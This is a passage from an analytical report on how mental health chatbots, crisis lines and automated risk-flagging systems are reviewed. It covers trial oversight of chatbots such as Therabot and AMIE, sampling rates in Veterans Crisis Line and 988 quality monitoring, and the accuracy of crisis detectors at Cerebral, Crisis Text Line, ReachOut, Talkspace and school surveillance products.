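The perfect score also covers only a small part of what users saw. Users averaged about 267 exchanges each, or some 21,600 in all, so at most about one in ten could have contained a generated reply. The readers checked whether the model had broken its rules, not whether the software had overlooked someone in danger, so their result doesn't estimate how many worrying messages the software missed.

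The readers reviewed the replies after the trial, so they could only measure the app, and the result depended on their checklist. A stricter list would have counted the remark about drinking as a failure. A 5% random sample of the replies would have had an 81% chance of missing all four that the readers disliked.

### Trials with partial review, live review or none reported

Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, had 125 adults use a prototype from Spring Health, a US mental health company, for two weeks in late 2025. Software screened every conversation for danger to the user or to others, and the researchers had set it to err on the side of flagging. Each flag triggered a clinician's review of the transcript within two hours.

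The software flagged ten people, and the clinicians decided none of them needed a phone call. Five of the alerts were for possible self-harm, but those users had mentioned either death in another context, such as a panic attack, or a risk factor, such as feeling like a burden.

The difference between this and Therabot's 15 safety interventions has several possible explanations. Spring Health's users may have been safer, since the company had turned away anyone with thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks. Its trial was also much shorter, and the two teams may have had different thresholds for contacting someone. The software may also have missed people, which the ten flagged transcripts can't rule out.

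Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses, was supervised more closely in a trial with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 people with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic talked to it beforehand. One of seven trained physicians watched each conversation live, with instructions to interrupt if the patient might harm someone, became very distressed by the chatbot, asked to stop or was at risk of clinical harm.

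The physicians never had to interrupt, but they spoke to each patient immediately afterwards and were told to correct any errors they had noticed. AMIE could therefore have made mistakes that a count of interruptions would leave out. The trial also excluded people whose main complaint was about mental health, because Google had not tested AMIE on such problems.

Many trials give far less information. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 21 studies of chatbots built for mental health. They identified seven with some form of human oversight during use, ranging from staff supervising every Therabot reply to researchers only staying in touch with users. Most of the other 14 reported no human monitoring.

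Only two of the 21 studies, the Therabot and Woebot trials, reported a formal process for recording adverse events, and none defined "adverse event". Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that crises and safety failures most likely went undetected. If one of these studies mentions no harm, readers can't tell whether anyone looked for it.

### Who took part, and who did the reading

The failure rates in these trials may not apply to a public service. Therabot's users answered online advertisements, and The Mental Elf notes that they may have been younger, keener on technology and more open to AI than most patients. Heinz and colleagues excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues. Campellone and colleagues excluded anyone with a suicide plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year. Spring Health screened 3,406 people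 to find 184 who were eligible.

These exclusions are sensible in an early trial, but they remove many of the people for whom a missed escalation would matter most. Therabot's users knew that researchers would read their messages, which may have made some more guarded. The groups were also small, so a harm that affected none of 106 users could still affect up to 2.8% of similar people.

The readers were also unusually motivated to read carefully. Jacobson had worked on Therabot for years, worried that it might contribute to a death, and lost sleep during the first half of the trial to keep up with the messages. A clinician reviewing a company's queue of conversations month after month might not catch as much.

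The trials also used older models. Therabot ran on versions of Falcon and Llama 2, and Woebot's trial mainly used a GPT-3 model that is now several generations old. Newer models may make fewer of the kinds of mistakes these reviewers found, or different ones. The rate of one correction per 2,000 user messages applies only to Therabot at the time of its trial.

### What physicians changed in a diagnostic chatbot's work

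The Therabot count of 28 includes only the problems that reviewers noticed and acted on. If they overlooked three in ten, the true number was 40. Finding out how many problems reviewers overlook requires checking their work.

Clinicians reviewed every conversation in an earlier Google study of AMIE, which used actors instead of patients and covered general medicine, not mental health care. For *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 scenarios and had actors play them out by text with guardrailed AMIE, a restricted version that could ask about symptoms but not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI agent checked every reply for such advice before the actor saw it.

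After the conversation, guardrailed AMIE wrote a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. One of 20 experienced primary care physicians later reviewed the case on a screen showing the transcript, the note and the draft side by side. The physician could edit the note and the draft, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

Two comparison groups, one of less experienced physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. The overseeing physicians didn't know whether a person or the AI had prepared each case. Another 19 physicians then judged the work before and after editing.

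Overseeing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That saving might seem small, given that the system had already done the interview and written everything up. Guardrailed AMIE's notes were long, and physicians spent slightly more time on them than on notes written by people. In interviews, physicians described reviewing and editing as hard work.

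The reviewing clinicians approved the message, with or without changes, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. They often shortened the notes, and they also added tests or more urgent care. They consistently removed confabulations, meaning details that did not match the conversation. Confabulations appeared about as often in the AI's notes as in those written by people. In one potentially serious case, guardrailed AMIE had left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

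The edits did much less for the diagnoses. According to the independent physicians, editing changed the quality of guardrailed AMIE's diagnoses as follows.

| Effect of the physician's edits | Scenarios | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Better diagnosis | 4 | 6.7% |
| No change | 43 | 71.7% |
| Worse diagnosis | 13 | 21.7% |

They also judged that the overseeing physician had not edited the patient message appropriately in 26 of the 60 scenarios (43.3%). In all of these cases, an experienced reader had the full transcript and instructions to act as if responsible for the patient. Many problems still got through, even with a sampling rate of 100%.

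Vedadi and colleagues, who all worked for Google's parent company Alphabet, give several reasons not to blame the reviewers alone. Guardrailed AMIE's first diagnosis was usually good, so there was more room to make it worse than to improve it. The overseeing physicians had no specific training for the task and could not question the patient directly. They may also have edited for one kind of reader, such as a patient, a colleague or an insurer, while the independent physicians had another in mind. Some of the 26 disputed messages may therefore reflect disagreement between competent doctors rather than oversights.

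Those explanations matter less for a mistake that reached the patient during the interview. The independent physicians found some individual medical advice in 10% of guardrailed AMIE's conversations, but considered none of it a definite breach. The overseeing physician could withhold the final message, but the patient had already read the chat.

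## What quality monitoring finds on crisis lines

Staff could read every message in trials with about a hundred chatbot users. Crisis lines receive far more contacts, so they check a small share by silent monitoring, in which a trained reviewer listens to or reads a crisis worker's contact, live or recorded, and scores it without taking part. Crisis lines have the longest record of reviewing a fraction of support conversations. Chatbots may fail in different ways from crisis workers, but a small sample has the same limits for both.

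### What researchers heard on monitored calls

Mishara and colleagues (2007) monitored 2,611 calls to 14 US crisis centres for *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention*. They compared what helpers did on the calls with models of good practice they had drawn up from earlier research and surveys of centres. The quality of the help varied greatly between centres.

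In 723 of 1,431 calls, just over half, the helper never asked whether the caller was suicidal, according to Joiner's (2007) summary of the results. Still, by the end of the call, 52% of callers were less confused and clearer about what to do next, and 40% were more hopeful. A listener who judged the calls only by how the caller sounded at the end could have passed many of them without noticing that the helper hadn't asked about suicide. Joiner argues that crisis work suffers when staff are reluctant to ask about suicidal thoughts and to keep exploring them.

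The study also recorded rarer and worse failures. Marginal Revolution's *Suicide help lines* (2007), a blog post that draws on a press account of the study, reports that helpers left 72 callers on hold until they hung up, screamed at or were rude to 76, and told four they might as well kill themselves. In 33 calls a suicide attempt was evidently under way, but helpers made only six rescue efforts. One of these callers passed out and the helper hung up. Some others ended the call themselves, so helpers were not to blame for every missing rescue.

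Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007), in *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2*, studied 1,085 suicidal callers to eight US centres and found that their suicidality fell significantly during the call. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) reports that, in the same research, staff started an emergency rescue in only 37.9% of cases where callers had acted to end their lives just before calling. The eight centres also differed considerably in how they handled imminent danger. These studies showed that the national network needed an explicit policy for callers at imminent risk, and they later shaped the safety questions its counsellors must ask.

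A decade later, Ramchand, Jaycox and colleagues (2016), in *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines*, monitored 241 calls live at ten hotlines in California. The share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% to 57% across hotlines. Hotlines also differed widely in how often staff asked about current risk, past suicidal thoughts and past attempts. With an average of 24 calls per hotline, chance alone could move a hotline's figure by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction, so ranking the ten would mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a range. RAND, the research institute behind the study, had simplified Gould's monitoring protocols partly so that crisis centres could use them to review their own calls.

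Monitors score behaviour that specialists have good reason to think helps, but the link between good scores and good outcomes is weaker than it may appear. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, found only two randomised trials, led by Gould and Mishara respectively. Most other studies took a single measurement or compared callers before and after a call, with no comparison group. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* reports that outside listeners have generally heard callers become less distressed or less suicidal during a call, but that no study had shown that hotlines lower a community's suicide rate, so a better score is not direct evidence of fewer deaths.

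### Silent monitoring at the Veterans Crisis Line

The Veterans Crisis Line, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs for veterans and their families, routinely monitors its contacts. GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025) counts about 3.8 million calls, chats and texts in the four fiscal years to September 2024, 83% of them calls. More than 1,000 crisis responders answer these contacts.

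Silent monitors score live or recorded contacts against 48 interaction standards, marking each one "successful", "not successful" or "not applicable". To be marked successful on suicide risk assessment, a responder must ask directly whether the caller is thinking of suicide and acknowledge whether suicidal thoughts are present. Asking "you aren't thinking of killing yourself, are you?" fails because it is phrased in the negative.

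After the contact, the monitor explains to the responder how to meet any standard they failed. If the responder has left a risk unaddressed, the monitor is supposed to alert the responder's supervisor for immediate review. In October 2022, a monitor was listening live when a caller hung up on a responder who had not kept the exchange conversational. The monitor alerted the supervisor, who coached the responder, and the responder contacted the caller to make sure they were safe. A monitor who heard a recording of the call a week later could still have corrected the responder, but the check on the caller would have come much later.

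### How small the sample is

The line aims to review 80% of its responders at least once every two-week pay period. With 1,000 responders and 26 pay periods, that comes to about 21,000 reviews a year. The line averaged about 950,000 contacts a year, so meeting the goal would mean reviewing roughly 2% of them. This is an estimate, as GAO does not give a rate.

The line seems to have reviewed more contacts than its goal required. GAO reports that monitors scored 43,613 contacts in fiscal year 2024 on giving a proper greeting, the most widely applicable standard. Because contacts grew by nearly 40% over the four years, the line probably handled about 1.1 million that year, which puts the sampling rate at about 4%. Some of the extra reviews may come from the line's separate internal goals for phone responders and for chat and text responders, since someone who does both jobs may need two reviews.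 US law also requires supervisors to monitor at least two calls a month for each responder. If GAO's figures leave those calls out, the total sampling rate would be nearer 6%.

Even the 2% goal requires staff that the line has sometimes lacked. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Veterans Crisis Line Implementation of 988 Press 1 Preparation and Leaders’ Response* (2024) examined how the line prepared for the July 2022 launch of the three-digit 988 number. Between July and December 2021, while the line was hiring rapidly, monitors reviewed only 42% to 73% of responders per period. Leaders told the inspectors that they had concentrated on hiring responders, not monitors, although the inspectors considered monitoring particularly important when responders are new. The line met its 80% goal from August to December 2022, but only by authorising overtime.

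The inspectors also found that the number of responders per supervisor had risen from about 10 to about 20. In a survey sent in May 2023, 85% of supervisors said they had more than ten staff. VA, however, gave the inspectors lower figures of 11.9 responders per supervisor in July 2022 and 8.8 by June 2024. GAO also found that the line generally kept to 10 responders per supervisor in early 2024. The figures are for different dates, so the ratio may have worsened and then recovered. The ratio matters for monitoring because supervisors do much of the coaching and have to act when a monitor reports an urgent risk.

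### Which standards responders fail

GAO calculated how often monitors marked each standard "not successful", excluding contacts where the standard did not apply. The first nine rows below list some of the standards that responders failed most often in at least one of the two years, and the last two rows are for comparison.

| Interaction standard | Failed, fiscal year 2023 | Failed, fiscal year 2024 |
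|---|---:|---:|
| Suicidal plan and intent | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| Capability for violent behaviour | 18.1% | 11.6% |
| Third-party interaction | 16.4% | 15.6% |
| Violence risk assessment | 15.9% | 14.5% |
| Safety plan for substance use | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| Plan for violent behaviour | 15.4% | 10.8% |
| Suicidal capability (past history and current means) | 14.9% | 12.3% |
| Documenting medical record information | 11.4% | 13.7% |
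| End-of-call satisfaction question | 9.6% | 12.4% |
| Suicide risk assessment | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Proper greeting | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Responders nearly always asked about suicide, but they were much less reliable on the harder follow-up questions. In fiscal year 2024, they failed to assess suicide risk properly in 859 of 34,094 contacts. They failed the standard on suicidal plan and intent in 1,990 of the 10,522 contacts where it applied. Checking transcripts for the word "suicide" would miss most of these failures, because the responder may have raised the subject without pursuing it.

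The 2.5% failure rate is far below the rate in the study by Mishara and colleagues, where helpers did not ask about suicide in half of calls. Some of the difference may be real progress, since crisis lines adopted explicit rules on suicide questions in the years between. But the two figures come from different services and scoring systems. Responders on the veterans line are also employees who know monitors may be listening, and the monitors can mark the standard "not applicable".

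If the reviewed contacts were typical, the 1,990 failures on plan and intent would correspond to about 50,000 across the whole line that year. This figure is rough because the goal spreads reviews across responders instead of drawing contacts at random, so busy responders' contacts are underrepresented. On one day in April or May 2024, for example, one responder handled 29 chats while five others handled one each. To estimate the failure rate across contacts, the line would have to weight reviews of busier responders more heavily.

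Since June 2023, the line's staff have examined the scores monthly and used them to issue "safety moments", short notices with tips on standards that many responders fail. GAO counted ten of these notices and found that they addressed standards with some of the highest numbers of failures. The September 2023 notice gave sample questions about suicidal plans and intent, an area responders had failed in about 20% of that month's applicable reviews.

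Whether the notices work is less clear. The failure rate on plan and intent fell by only about one percentage point between the two years, which could be chance. Failures on suicidal capability and capability for violence fell by enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but failures on medical records and the satisfaction question rose. The line was also adding staff and changing procedures, and it has no comparison group of responders who did not receive the notices. Its officials told GAO that they were still working out how to measure the notices' effect.

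### What 988 centres have to review

Other callers to 988 reach a network of more than 200 independent centres, which follow different rules. *Saving Lives in America* (2024), a plan from SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, requires centres to monitor 0.5% to 3% of their contacts each month. The network's administrator assigns each centre a random sample of calls, chats or texts. The centre scores them on a standard form, live or from recordings, and the administrator reviews the results.

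In September 2025 the network received about 673,000 contacts. Reviewing 0.5% of them would mean about 3,400 reviews that month, and reviewing 3% would mean about 20,000. An individual centre may have very few to review. The Mississippi Department of Mental Health's *Mississippi DMH 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers Quality Assurance Plan* applies the same range to the state's two centres, which together answered about 16,000 calls, texts and chats in fiscal year 2024. At that volume, the two centres together would have to review 7 to 40 contacts a month.

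SAMHSA also expects 90% of counsellors to score at least 70% every month, and each centre to score at least 70% overall every quarter. Samples this small make the monthly target hard to assess. If a counsellor takes 100 contacts a month and the centre reviews a random 0.5%, it has a 61% chance of reviewing none of them. At 3% the chance falls to 5%, but the score would still come from about three contacts. An average can also hide the most important omission. If a form weighted every item equally, a counsellor could score well above 70% without ever asking about suicide.

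When a counsellor's or a centre's scores stay too low for two quarters in a row, the administrator steps in and can take a counsellor off contacts until performance improves. Centres must also report a death or other serious outcome within 24 hours of discovering it, so reviewers learn of these cases even if they aren't in the sample.

Centres also ask callers whether they would use 988 again in a crisis, and *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) treats callers' perceptions of their care as one measure of the service's effectiveness. But a caller can be grateful for a conversation in which the counsellor never asked about suicide.

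The figures that SAMHSA publishes for the whole network mostly measure access. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that SAMHSA judges the network's capacity mainly by the number of contacts, the share that centres answer and the average time to answer. SAMHSA also publishes the average length of conversations. None of these figures shows whether a counsellor asked the right questions. GAO was examining routing and capacity, not the conversations, and it discusses quality assurance only in describing the 2024 plan. A network could answer more than 90% of contacts within seconds and still have the problem that Mishara and colleagues found.

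Quality monitoring also has to compete for money. Officials in four of the eleven states and territories GAO interviewed said funding was a challenge for their centres. *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* cites a 2024 national survey in which 73% of crisis system leaders and 988 centre directors said enough funding for quality monitoring would be "very important" to the service's success.

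### Habits, procedures and single contacts

If a supervisor had reviewed a random 2% of the calls in the study by Mishara and colleagues, the chance of hearing at least one example of each failure would have depended on how common that failure was.

| Failure | Calls in the study | Chance that a 2% sample includes at least one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helper did not ask about suicide | 723 | over 99.9% |
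| Helper screamed at or was rude to the caller | 76 | 78% |
| Caller left on hold until they hung up | 72 | 77% |
| Attempt under way and no rescue effort | 27 | 42% |
| Helper told the caller they might as well kill themselves | 4 | 8% |

The supervisor would certainly have learned that helpers were not asking about suicide, and would have known roughly how often. But the supervisor would have had a 92% chance of missing all four calls in which a helper told someone in crisis that they might as well die.

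The Veterans Crisis Line improves its chances of finding bad habits by spreading reviews across its staff. At a review rate of 4%, a responder gets about 44 reviews a year, and the standard on plan and intent applies in about 11 of them. If the responder fails to meet that standard one time in five, there is a 91% chance that at least one review shows a failure. At the goal of 2%, the standard applies in about five reviews, and the chance falls to 67%. A chatbot service has no counsellors to spread its reviews across, and although it could divide them by type of user or kind of problem, it would first have to know which divisions matter.

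Monitors can miss a faulty procedure even when they review the calls it affects. In March 2024 the line began sending callers with complex needs, including frequent or abusive callers, to ordinary responders whenever its specialist unit was busy. Ordinary responders took more than 6,000 such calls by September, and 84% of these responders had not had the specialist training as of March 2025. Monitors were scoring calls handled by both groups, but the line had not compared how well each group handled these callers. VA agreed to make the comparison after GAO recommended it.

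Monitors also can't score a conversation that never begins. In August 2024 the line introduced chat software that could pass a person back and forth between two responders, both away from their desks. Between August and November, it redirected 191 chats at least twice. Anyone who gave up waiting left no exchange for a monitor to read, so finding this fault required the software's routing records.

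The line defines a "critical incident" as an event in which its own actions, omissions or technical failures created a significant risk of serious harm. It recorded 143 of these between October 2022 and March 2024, or about one for every 11,000 contacts. Monitors sampling 4% of contacts would have come across about six of them. Eight of the incidents were deaths by suicide, and a random 4% sample would have had a 72% chance of including none of the contacts involved.

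The failures that monitors hear every week can also contribute to rare disasters. In one critical incident, someone phoned because they were worried about a suicidal veteran, and the responder told them to call 911 themselves. The crisis line later decided that the responder should have set up a joint call with emergency services. In fiscal year 2024, monitors gave responders failing scores in 469 of the 3,011 interactions they scored with third parties like this caller. Coaching responders on these interactions may prevent a serious error that monitors would probably never have heard.

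The line relies on reports to find the grave contacts. When it learns of a suicide or other incident after a contact, its policy is to have silent monitors review what the responder did. GAO examined 17 critical incidents and found that the line had reviewed all of them and coached the responder where appropriate. The line might still tell the caller or the family nothing. In July 2024 it withdrew its procedure for disclosing the most serious cases, after VA lawyers and ethics staff advised that the policy behind it did not apply to a non-clinical service. VA agreed to GAO's recommendation to establish a new procedure.

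Reports can lead reviewers to a contact that a sample would almost certainly have missed, such as the 2021 text exchange after which a veteran died within the hour. But someone has to know about the death and connect it with the line. Otherwise, the contact will probably remain among the 96% that monitors never score.

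## Risk flags that decide what clinicians read

A crisis line may learn of its most serious contacts only when someone reports a death. Software that flags risky messages can get them read sooner, but readers may then see only the messages it selects. Cerebral, a US online mental health company, began using one such system, Crisis Message Detector 1, in October 2022. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system worked and what it found in its first month. Several of the researchers worked for Cerebral.

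### How Cerebral's detector worked

Cerebral's patients could write to their care teams by chat, often about appointments or medication, but some wrote when they were in crisis. Staff took more than nine hours on average to respond, so a patient in danger could wait most of a day.

The developers counted a message as a crisis if it showed possible suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence or self-injury. They included ambiguous messages such as "I need help", which might come from someone who only wanted to book an appointment.

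Every ten minutes, a script collected the latest messages and checked them against a list of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts". Only messages with at least one of these terms went on to a logistic regression, a statistical formula that adds up weights for the words and short phrases in a message and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

The developers set the model's weights using 1,202 hand-labelled messages, including 382 crisis messages. They found 365 of the crisis messages through a log of patients whom staff knew to have been in crisis. The model therefore learned to recognise crises mainly from patients who had told someone, and may have been worse at detecting them in patients who hadn't.

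If a message scored above the cutoff, the script posted it to the crisis team's Slack channel with a link to the patient's record. A crisis specialist read it and clicked "appropriately flagged" or "inappropriately flagged". Other staff handled unflagged messages as usual and had to pass on any crisis they noticed.

### Twenty false alarms for one miss

A lower cutoff catches more crises but produces more false alarms. To choose a cutoff, the developers asked six people, including clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing the answers, the group settled on 20.

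Suppose a message has probability p of being a crisis, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 20. Leaving the message unflagged has an expected cost of 20p, because a miss occurs only if the message is a crisis. Flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p, because a false alarm occurs only if it isn't. Flagging is cheaper when

20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21

The system should therefore flag any message with more than a 4.8% chance of being a crisis. That cutoff works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. Cerebral's scores tended to be too high, because crises made up about a third of the training messages but a far smaller share of messages in practice. The developers chose the cutoff that gave the smallest weighted total of misses and false alarms on their training data, and report it as 0.01. With accurate probabilities, a cutoff of 0.01 would mean counting a miss as 99 times as bad as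 a false alarm.

In Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024), Swaminathan argues that the clinical teams who will use a model, rather than its developers, should choose its cutoff. The clinical teams know how a delay could affect a patient, and they have to read the alerts. Using a fixed ratio also means treating the day's fiftieth false alarm as no more harmful than the first, which is wrong if a long run of false alarms makes readers less attentive.

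### The first month of alerts

Patients sent 102,471 messages in October 2022, about 3,300 a day, and about 0.5% of them were crisis messages. The word list filtered out 92,676, leaving 9,795 for the model to score. Swaminathan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97.5% and a positive predictive value of 66%.

These figures imply about 780 alerts over the month, or roughly 25 a day, with 17 real crises and eight false alarms. On the worst day, just under half of the alerts were real. Even so, the specialists had a manageable queue, and most of what they read needed their attention.

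Specialists typically marked an alert within about a minute of its appearing. The median time from a patient sending a message to a specialist marking the alert was between 8 and 13 minutes, depending on the day, and most of that was spent waiting for the script to run.

The improvement from nine hours is probably real, but the two figures measure different things. The nine-hour figure is an average response time for chat messages, and a few very long waits can raise an average without affecting the median. The newer figure covers only flagged messages and measures the time until the specialist clicks a button, which may happen before anyone contacts the patient. It also leaves out crisis messages that the system missed, whose senders may have waited much longer.

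### The crises it missed

Specialists judged the alerts, but nobody systematically checked the unflagged messages. If a colleague noticed and reported a crisis in an unflagged message, a specialist recorded the miss. The researchers presumed that all other unflagged messages were safe. They expected few omissions because company policy required staff to report all crises, but staff can report only the crises they recognise. The sensitivity figure is therefore open to verification bias.

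The paper's counts of missed crises are also inconsistent. Its failure analysis covers 17 misses, including four messages that the word list filtered out, which contained phrases missing from the list, such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". But a table in the same paper shows 28 crises among the messages that the list filtered out. The sensitivity depends on which of these crises are counted.

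| Crises included | Caught | Total | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only those that passed the word list | 516 | 529 | 97.5% |
| Those, plus 4 that the list stopped | 516 | 533 | 96.8% |
| Those, plus 28 that the list stopped | 516 | 557 | 92.6% |

The published 97.5% matches the first row, so it reflects the model's misses but leaves out the word list's. If the word list missed 28 crises, the whole system missed 41, about three times as many as the model alone. The paper also gives the list's sensitivity as 99.3%, which fits four misses but not 28.

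Unreported crises could make a bigger difference. If one in 1,000 unflagged messages was a crisis that nobody reported, the system missed about 100 more people and its sensitivity was about 81%. Cerebral could have checked for these misses with an elusion test, which involves reading a random sample of unflagged messages. If a sample of 3,000 had contained no crises, the upper limit on misses would have been about 100, and sensitivity would have been at least 83%. The messages that the list stopped had a median length of 83 characters, so one person could probably have read the sample in a day or two.

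It would be harder to justify reading every message that the list stopped in order to find people in danger. Even with 28 crises among them, staff would have to read about 3,300 messages to find each one, whereas Cerebral had decided to accept 20 false alarms to avoid one miss.

### Why the detector looked so much worse in testing

Specificity is the share of harmless messages that the model doesn't flag. When the developers tested the model on 481 older messages before launch, its specificity was 12%. In live use it was 97%. Both figures cover only messages that passed the word list.

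| | Test before launch | Live use, October 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Messages scored | 481 | 9,795 |
| Share that were crises | 33% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 97.5% |
| Specificity | 12% | 97% |
| Positive predictive value | 35% | 66% |
| Median score of a harmless message | 0.079 | 0.019 |

With a specificity of 12% in October, the crisis team would have received about 280 alerts a day instead of 25.

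Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how they built the test set. Because crises were so rare, the team added messages that patients had sent in the week before a known crisis. Some of those messages did not count as crises but looked very similar, such as "I used to want things, now I don't want anything". Harmless messages in live use were shorter and easier to recognise.

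The harder messages probably explain some of the gap, but they can't explain most of it. Of the 820 harmless messages the developers labelled for training and testing, 241 came from the week before a crisis and 579 came from a random sample of messages that had passed the word list. They split the pool at random, so about 70% of the harmless test messages should have been ordinary ones. If the model had left 97% of those unflagged, its specificity would have been at least 68%, even if it had flagged all the hard ones.

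The higher share of crises doesn't explain it either, because specificity is calculated only from harmless messages.

A more likely explanation is that the live system, which produced 25 alerts a day, used a higher cutoff. The paper gives 0.01 for both, but that cutoff would have flagged more than half of the harmless live messages. A quarter of them scored above 0.069, so the cutoff must have been higher than that to leave 97% unflagged, unless the published scores are wrong. Another service that copied the 0.01 cutoff could get far more alerts than its staff could read.

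### Triage at Crisis Text Line, ReachOut and Talkspace

A missed flag does less harm if someone will see the message anyway. At Crisis Text Line, the flag decides who gets help first, but counsellors also answer texters who aren't flagged. In its early years, the service moved texters up the queue if they used words such as "die" or "suicide". The Mack Institute's *This Nonprofit Is Using AI to Power 24/7 Counseling* reports that this sent people who wrote that they were not suicidal to the front.

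Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that a redesigned machine learning model produced 52% fewer false alarms and 13% fewer misses on more than 45,000 new conversations. According to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, its model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk from their opening messages alone. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a drop in high-risk texters' median wait from eight minutes to three.

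Crisis Text Line's 86% is lower than Cerebral's 97.5%, but Crisis Text Line had a better way to find its misses because its counsellors talked to both flagged and unflagged texters and recorded their risk in a survey afterwards. The survey could still miss people who gave up waiting or whose counsellor never asked about suicide.

ReachOut, an Australian youth service, used flags on a public forum where people aged 14 to 25 support one another. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019) studied software that labelled each post green, amber, red or crisis. Amber, red and crisis posts stayed on a to-do list for moderators until one of them replied. In the 323 days after moderators had trained with the software, it put 9,445 of 31,453 posts on the list. That was about 29 a day, or 30% of all posts, whereas Cerebral's system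 flagged less than 1% of messages. Only about one post a day received the crisis label.

Milne and colleagues also ran the software on four years of earlier posts so they could compare moderators' behaviour before and after launch. The results for posts labelled "crisis" were as follows.

| | Before launch | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posts that received a moderator's reply | 80.6% | 81.6% |
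| Median time to a reply | 2 hours 23 minutes | 29 minutes |

The flag seems to have helped moderators answer crisis posts faster, but not to answer more of them. Moderators already found most of these posts on their own. New volunteers also joined at about the time of the training, and the number of moderators online predicted the speed of replies better than the software did. Even after training, 59 of the 320 crisis posts got no reply from a moderator, though other members or trainee moderators may have answered some.

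Those results depend on the software labelling posts correctly. If it labelled a real crisis green, the study counted any delay in answering it under green posts. Milne and colleagues warn that moderators who rely on the list may stop looking elsewhere, which would make such mistakes more dangerous. They set the software to favour catching urgent posts over avoiding false alarms, and let ordinary members add posts to the list. Moderators answered more green posts after training than before launch, so they had not stopped looking at the rest of the forum.

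Talkspace, a text therapy company, has used an alert model since 2019. In a 2023 press release, Talkspace said the model distinguished risky content from other content with 83% accuracy compared with a human expert. The research behind the model, *Just in time crisis response* by Bantilan, Malgaroli and colleagues (2020), reports a different measure, an area under the curve (AUC) of 82.78 out of 100. This means the model gives a randomly chosen risky passage a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time.

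An AUC isn't enough to work out how many alerts or misses a model will produce, because both depend on the cutoff. Suppose a model has 83% sensitivity and 83% specificity, and 1% of messages are risky. Only about one alert in 21 would be correct. Talkspace's model may do much better, but a therapist can't tell from the 83% what share of its alerts are likely to be real.

### Software that scans pupils' messages

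Schools use similar flags on a much larger scale. One product, GoGuardian, monitors about 27 million US students, according to *The free school laptop comes home with a spy inside* (Komando, 2026). *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor students. Ten advertised automated flagging, but only six mentioned a team of human reviewers. Twelve monitored students around the clock, but only two had staff who responded to crises. At the other companies, an alert at 2 a.m. may wait until someone at the school sees it.

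Reliable false-alarm rates for these products are scarce. Jackson (2026), in *Your Kids Are Being Watched*, reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that GoGuardian produced more false alarms than accurate alerts. The software had flagged Bible verses containing the word "naked". This account is second-hand and covers all alerts, not just those about suicide.

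The best available evidence on the problem comes from *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026), in which teenage volunteers installed an app that recorded what they typed on their phones. Trained staff labelled all 171,468 entries from 22 of them and found 749 related to suicide, or 0.44%. The researchers then compared the results of several automatic methods with these labels.

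The study's own list of terms, which included teenage slang such as "kms" ("kill myself") and "sewer slide", caught 86% of the suicide-related entries, and 57% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, also caught 86%, but only 36% of its flags were correct. It would have produced about 1,150 false alarms, compared with 490 for the study's list. The suicide terms from Cerebral's list did worse than both, so a list written for adult patients may not work well for teenagers.

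"Suicide-related" was also a broad category. It included jokes, song lyrics, worries about friends and one participant's message, "missed the bus kms". In a larger group of 208 participants, staff read all 8,247 entries that the researchers' list had flagged and judged 53% to be suicide-related. They estimated that only 14.5% of those expressed the writer's own current and serious suicidal thoughts or behaviour. These figures imply that roughly one flag in 13 marked the kind of entry a school would most want to know about.

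Schools might see an even lower share. Bloom and colleagues recruited many of their participants because they were at high risk of suicide. In a younger group at lower risk, only 0.06% of entries were related to suicide, and more of the word lists' flags were false. Pupils who know their school is watching may also avoid obvious words or use another device.

Some of the other flags are still useful. Participants with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour also wrote about other people's suicidal thoughts and offered support more often than other participants did, but they joked about suicide no more often. A reader who separates out the jokes can therefore make the flags much more useful, if the school has someone with time to do it.

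### Language models on real messages

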